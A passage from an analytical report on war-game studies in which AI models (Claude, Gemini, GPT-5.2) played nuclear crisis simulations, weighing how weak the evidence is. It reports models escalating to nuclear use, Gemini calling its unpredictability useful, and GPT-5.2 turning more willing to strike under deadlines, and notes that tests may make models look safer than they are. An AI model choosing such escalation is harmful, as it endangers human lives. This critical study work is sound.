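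These figures are weak evidence about whether deterrence would work between A and B. Most of the actions came during a fight over territory, where the aim was often to compel the opponent rather than deter it. The count would also mostly miss successful deterrence, because a crisis in which both sides held back would add few or no nuclear-level actions. And there is no comparison to show how often the opponents would have de-escalated without a threat.

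Some of the behaviour also came from the prompts, which described one of the two leaders as risk-tolerant and unpredictable. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might never come again. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a useful tool, it was partly repeating the description of its character.

The games in which models played against themselves look relevant to how copies of a model would treat each other. Claude's game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Gemini's reached it on the first turn and ended on the ninth. GPT-5.2's lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. But each model played itself only once, and each game used a different scenario, so the differences could be due to the models, the scenarios or both.

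In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was cautious when a crisis had no deadline and lost all four of its games against other models, but with a deadline it won six of eight and was far more willing to use nuclear weapons. A single encounter resembles the last turn before a deadline because there is no later chance to recover from a mistake, so a model may look safer in open-ended tests than it would be in a single encounter. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

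Developers replace these models quickly, and newer versions may behave differently. Two of the fifteen models in Cobben and colleagues' study were withdrawn before the researchers could repeat their tests. Payne's results also show how little one can infer from a few games. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn.
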